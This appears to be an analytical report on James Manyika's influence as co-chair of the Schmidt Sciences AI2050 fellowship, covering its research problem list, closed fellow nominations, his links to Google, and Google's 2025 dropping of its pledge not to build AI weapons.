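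This is close to problem 3, on safety and control, and to problem 8, which warns against racing to develop AI at the expense of safety. It is also consistent with what he said on the Future of Life Institute podcast before AI2050 existed. He argued there, as he later did at Chatham House, that even a small existential risk justifies work on it. He also gave two reasons why AI could be unusually hard to control. Engineers normally improve a technology by trying it, finding faults and fixing them, but with AGI they may not get a second attempt. It is also harder for governments to detect an AI system and trace who used it than to do the same for a nuclear or chemical weapon. This second difficulty helps explain why problem 8 asks for verifiable AI treaties.

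The 2026 *Daedalus* introduction applies the same rule to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Manyika wrote that this could make AI better at discovery, but could also pose unprecedented risks if it outpaced people's ability to keep AI safe and govern it. Self-improving systems were already among the examples in Problem 3.

The rule that capabilities should not outrun safety also goes further than the list, because it implies that developers should slow down whenever safety falls behind. Manyika did not include that condition in problem 1, which treats progress towards AGI as something to achieve. In the reported remarks, he did not say who should decide that AI had moved too fast, or what a regulator should do about it. Problem 8 is more concrete here, since it mentions treaties and the governance of the most capable systems. Manyika told Newton in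 May that, since the UN body's work, countries had made little progress on putting even basic principles into practice.

### Did his writing shape the list?

These similarities do not prove that the problems on AI2050's list came from Manyika's research, because both may draw on the same earlier work. The best way to check is to compare them with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which Manyika cites as a source.

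Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already included a section on the economy. They asked which jobs machines would automate and when, how AI might disrupt markets, which policies could limit the damage and whether economic statistics would capture the effects. They also asked what allows people who do not need to work to flourish, which anticipated problem 10. Their other priorities included keeping control of advanced AI, autonomous weapons, security and privacy. The presence of work, leisure, control or weapons on the working list is therefore weak evidence of Manyika's personal influence. MGI's two reports came out in 2017, too late to be the source of the 2015 priorities. But Manyika helped to draw up those priorities while he was at MGI, so some of the economic questions may have come from him.

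Access and science are better evidence of Manyika's influence on the list. The 2015 research agenda mentioned ending disease and poverty as possible benefits of AI, but it did not cover scientific discovery or the part that poorer countries should play in developing AI. Manyika had talked about both at MGI, and the wording of problem 5 includes "a particular eye towards" countries and people who are not leading in AI. However, many other people shared these interests, and Manyika wrote in his 2022 introduction that scientific discovery had long motivated leading AI researchers. He is more likely to have made sure the subjects were included than to have thought of them first.

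The list uses some of the same terms that Manyika used on the podcast before AI2050 began. He named causal reasoning and "higher-level cognition or meta-level cognition" as unsolved problems on the way to AGI, and problem 1 lists causal reasoning and "higher/meta-level cognition". He also spoke of "goal corruption", which is in problem 3. He said that people needed to identify the things they "have to get right" about AI and make sure that someone was funding work on them, which is close to a description of AI2050.

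Manyika last updated the list in June 2023, so his later statements cannot have shaped it. The UN body that gave him the term "missed use" began work later that year, and the new *Daedalus* issue and his remarks on regulation date from 2026. MGI's most distinctive findings came early enough to shape the list, but it includes neither the distinction between tasks and occupations nor the warnings about wages and retraining. Those would probably have been the first items if Manyika had simply turned his own research into a list of problems.

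## How fellows are chosen, and Manyika's position at Google

### From nomination to award

Researchers cannot apply to AI2050. Schmidt Sciences relies on closed nominations and has not said who may nominate, how many names it receives or what share of them succeed. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the programme's directory, describes Senior Fellowships for established leaders and Early Career Fellowships for postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure. The programme generally reserves five senior and 15 early-career places a year, but awards more when the candidates are unusually strong. It has named more than 15 Early Career Fellows every year since the first.

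A Schmidt Sciences job advertisement for an associate gives the fullest public account of what happens after a nomination. The associate would manage the selection, assess candidates and their proposals with the director of the organization's AI institute, help with due diligence and coordinate expert reviews. After approval, the associate would work on the grant with the manager of grantee affairs. Schmidt Sciences has not said whether the director, the co-chairs or the Schmidts approve the awards, nor has it named the expert reviewers.

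In 2022 Schmidt Futures offered each Early Career Fellow up to $300,000 over two years. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million over two years to that year's 25 fellows. The 28 fellows of 2025 are sharing $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge. The average award rose from about $480,000 in 2024 to about $640,000 in 2025, but the increase mainly covers the third year.

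ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported in October that the 2026 cohort also has 28 fellows, six Senior and 22 Early Career. One of the Early Career Fellows is Juan Carlos Perdomo, a computer scientist at New York University. He studies how public institutions use AI to distribute scarce resources, such as when they decide which patients see a doctor or which unemployed people get job training. He plans to develop the theory needed to make such systems efficient and fair, and to test it with government agencies. Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, his profile on the AI2050 website, lists the project under Responsibility, one of the four groups on the working list. The project could just as easily have been listed elsewhere, since fairness is part of problem 2 and government institutions are the subject of problem 9.

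David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia, is one of the six Senior Fellows. He will receive $1 million over three years, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. Developers usually try to make AI reflect the values people already have. Danks will study what happens when AI changes those values, so that people and AI keep altering each other. His project would suit the Co-evolve group, but it is also relevant to alignment, because a system may stop fitting people's values after it changes them.

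Two other senior projects are close to the examples in problem 1. Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, wants to build AI that learns about cause and effect by acting and experimenting. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at MIT, is working on how to turn patterns that AI detects into theories scientists can test (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*).

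The list is broad enough to cover almost any serious AI research, so the people who nominate and select fellows have most of the influence over who gets the money.

Their choices have favoured the United States. By 2025 AI2050 had 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries, according to the University of Cambridge. About 70 of them work in the US, judging by the affiliations in the directory, and only six work outside North America and Europe, in India, Singapore and South Africa. None is at a Latin American institution, although Schmidt Futures said at the launch that fellows would come from that region too. Closed nominations probably contribute to this, because people tend to nominate researchers they know. An open call would let researchers apply directly, which would suit a programme whose ten problems include wider participation in AI, but a small staff would have many more proposals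 to read.

### Fellows from Manyika's circle

Schmidt Futures announced the first five Senior Fellows before it had explained how nominations would work. It said in its launch release that details of "the nomination approach" would follow in the coming months. Four of the five (Brynjolfsson, Rus, Russell and Tasioulas, but not Percy Liang) also wrote for the *Daedalus* issue that Manyika was editing. Contributors to that issue were among those invited to join the programme's expert group.

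Manyika had other links to the four. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked both him and Brynjolfsson for feedback in their 2015 research priorities, so Manyika, Brynjolfsson and Russell had been in the same circle for years. According to his AI2050 biography, Manyika advises MIT's College of Computing and is a distinguished fellow in AI ethics at Oxford, the universities where Rus and Tasioulas work. The biography also calls him co-chair of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. This slightly overstates his role, because the lab's *Advisory Group* page lists him as co-chair of that group, not of the lab. An adviser has less say than a director, but a funder would normally still want the connection declared.

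None of this proves favouritism. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Rus runs one of the world's largest AI laboratories, and Brynjolfsson and Tasioulas are among the best-known people in their fields. A funder who had never met Manyika might well have chosen all four. Manyika had presumably asked them to write for *Daedalus* for the same reasons.

The overlap then shrank.

| Year | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Senior Fellows who wrote for the 2022 *Daedalus* issue |
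|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 2 (Fei-Fei Li, Tobias Rees) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 1 (Yejin Choi) |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 0 |

In 2026, Danks, Mullainathan, Schölkopf and Francis Bach, a French computer scientist, were among the six Senior Fellows, and none of them had written for the issue either. One explanation is that the founders picked the first group themselves and the staff have since built a process that reaches further. Another is that the issue had a limited number of authors and the programme had already funded the most obvious candidates. Both are probably partly true.

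Counting *Daedalus* authors also misses ties that became visible only after an award. David Autor became a Senior Fellow in 2024 and published an essay with Manyika the next year. Kelly Chibale, a Senior Fellow from 2023, wrote for the 2026 *Daedalus* issue that Manyika introduced. Later work together can't have influenced the earlier awards, and introducing fellows to influential people is one of the programme's purposes. But these ties show that Manyika's professional circle and the fellowship are still closely connected.

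Manyika has disagreed with fellows in public despite the connection. In his interview with Platformer, he was sceptical about Brynjolfsson's study of young workers, even though he co-chairs the advisory group of Brynjolfsson's lab.

### Where Google's interests could enter

The Schmidts pay for AI2050, so Google cannot threaten to withdraw the money if a fellow publishes something it dislikes. That makes the conflict of interest milder than when a technology company funds academics directly. Manyika might still steer the programme towards research that helps his employer, or away from research that could hurt it, perhaps without noticing.

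Nobody appears to have published a criticism of AI2050 on these grounds. There may be nothing to criticise, but the nominations and reviews are private, so outsiders have little to examine.

Manyika's influence is easiest to check in the working list, which is public. The list includes subjects that might lead to costly rules for Google, which he could have left out if he had wanted to protect the company. Problem 5 includes competition and network effects, both sensitive subjects for a company of Google's size, and problem 8 includes the governance of the most capable AI systems. Problem 1 is more convenient for Google, since the company also wants more powerful AI, but many researchers with no link to Google would have listed it too.

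The appropriate safeguard for the list is disclosure, so that readers can judge it knowing who compiled it. AI2050's biography of Manyika now begins with his job at Google, which the launch release had left out. He also had another link to the company's AI research, as his biography in the 2022 *Daedalus* issue lists him as a research fellow of DeepMind, which Google already owned.

Nominations are much harder to check. Someone who works closely with Google might nominate its academic partners, and a critic of the company might never be nominated. Schmidt Sciences could publish the names of its nominators, or at least their institutions, but has done neither.

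The usual safeguards in selecting fellows are outside review and recusal, where people step aside from decisions in which they have a personal or financial interest. Schmidt Sciences uses expert reviewers but has not said whether they work outside the organisation or how much weight their opinions carry. It has published no recusal rule, though it may well have an internal one, and Manyika may take no part in choosing fellows. Recusing him would still leave a link to Google, since Schmidt ran the company for ten years.

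Publication has the clearest safeguard. Schmidt Sciences describes the work it supports as "open-source and published", which would prevent Google from keeping useful results to itself or suppressing unwelcome ones. However, open publication can't reveal which projects the programme turned down, and a bias in selection would harm those projects.

The choice of fellows is somewhat reassuring. AI2050 has funded Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of advanced AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. A programme run for the convenience of AI companies would probably have avoided them. But Google says it takes AI safety seriously too, so funding safety researchers is a weak test of the programme's independence from Google. Funding research on the company's market power, its use of personal data or its military contracts would be a better test.

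### Google's pledge on weapons

Manyika's two roles have come closest to conflict over military AI. Google published its first AI principles in 2018, after employees objected to its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project that Fortune (2025) described as research into using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights.

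On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported for Bloomberg that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had disappeared from the company's website. When they asked about it, a spokesperson sent them a blog post, which Fortune reported was written by Demis Hassabis and Manyika.

That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, confirms the new principles but mentions neither weapons nor the abandoned pledge. Google said it made the update because AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and because governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks for developing it safely. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Google argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and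 governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

The new principles replace a ban with case-by-case judgement. Google says it will consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and whether the work needs specially developed technology or only widely available products. It also promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and Quartz noted a commitment to "appropriate human oversight".

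The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the wording was vague enough to permit military and surveillance uses. That is a fair reading, since a company can weigh benefits against risks and still decide to build a weapon.

The change does not strictly contradict the working list, because the goal in problem 8 is the "governance of autonomous weapons" rather than a ban on them. A company could sell AI to armed forces and still support strict international rules. In the same post, Google announced a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedures for handling dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. The update covers theft of the models, misuse, and AI that deliberately undermines human control, so it makes some progress on problems 3 and 8.

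But a leading AI company's promise not to build weapons was a modest form of governance, and Google gave it up, partly because of international competition. Problem 8 on the list Manyika compiled includes a warning against races that sacrifice safety, and he later signed Google's explanation of the decision. There is no public information on how much say he had in it.

There is no sign that AI2050 changed its position to match. Autonomous weapons are still on the working list, which Manyika last updated in 2023. A nominee who wanted to study what companies do after dropping such pledges would be a harder case, because Google would be an obvious company to examine and Manyika signed the announcement. He should clearly have no part in that decision, but AI2050 has no published rule that would exclude him.

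### The economist and the executive

In the Platformer interview, Casey Newton pointed out that Manyika works for one of the biggest beneficiaries of the AI boom, and asked how he knows whether he is hearing the labour economist in his head or the Google executive. Manyika replied that he hears both, but "less the SVP at Google" than the AI researcher, whom he contrasted with the more cautious economist.

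This was a candid account of his two ways of thinking about AI, but he answered as a researcher rather than an executive, and so avoided the question about his employer. His views on jobs are easier to defend against suspicion of Google's influence, because he formed most of them at McKinsey, years before Google hired him. They also happen to suit Google. Manyika told Platformer that talk of wiping out half of all jobs was scaring people and could limit the good that AI does, and a company that sells AI has the same reason to want calmer talk.

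Manyika sounded more like a Google executive elsewhere in the interview. When Newton asked whether AI would widen inequality, Manyika said that he worried about it a lot and that no law of economics guarantees that everyone will benefit. He then described Google's range of models, including the Gemma models, which anyone can download, as part of the company's attempt to widen access. Cheap and open models may well help, but an economist who wasn't representing an employer would probably have started with wages or taxes.

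There is still a good case for a co-chair from industry. AI2050 aims to fund work that is hard to fund elsewhere, and an executive who oversees a large research organisation has a good idea of what companies already fund and what they will never fund. Manyika also knows about technical progress before it becomes public, which helps a programme that makes three-year grants in a fast-moving field. Early Career Fellows are supposed to receive introductions as well as money, and few academics could offer better introductions than he can.

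Schmidt probably didn't choose him for this reason, though. Manyika joined Google only weeks before the launch, so he and Schmidt had most likely planned AI2050 while he was still at McKinsey. His new job brought both the benefits of having an insider and the conflict of interest, and both grew in 2023 when he took charge of Google Research.

Schmidt Sciences could reduce the conflict with little effort and keep most of the benefits. It could state what the co-chairs decide, name its reviewers after each round, and require anyone with a stake in a nominee's work to step aside. Manyika could still tell the staff which problems industry is neglecting without having a say in who gets the grants.
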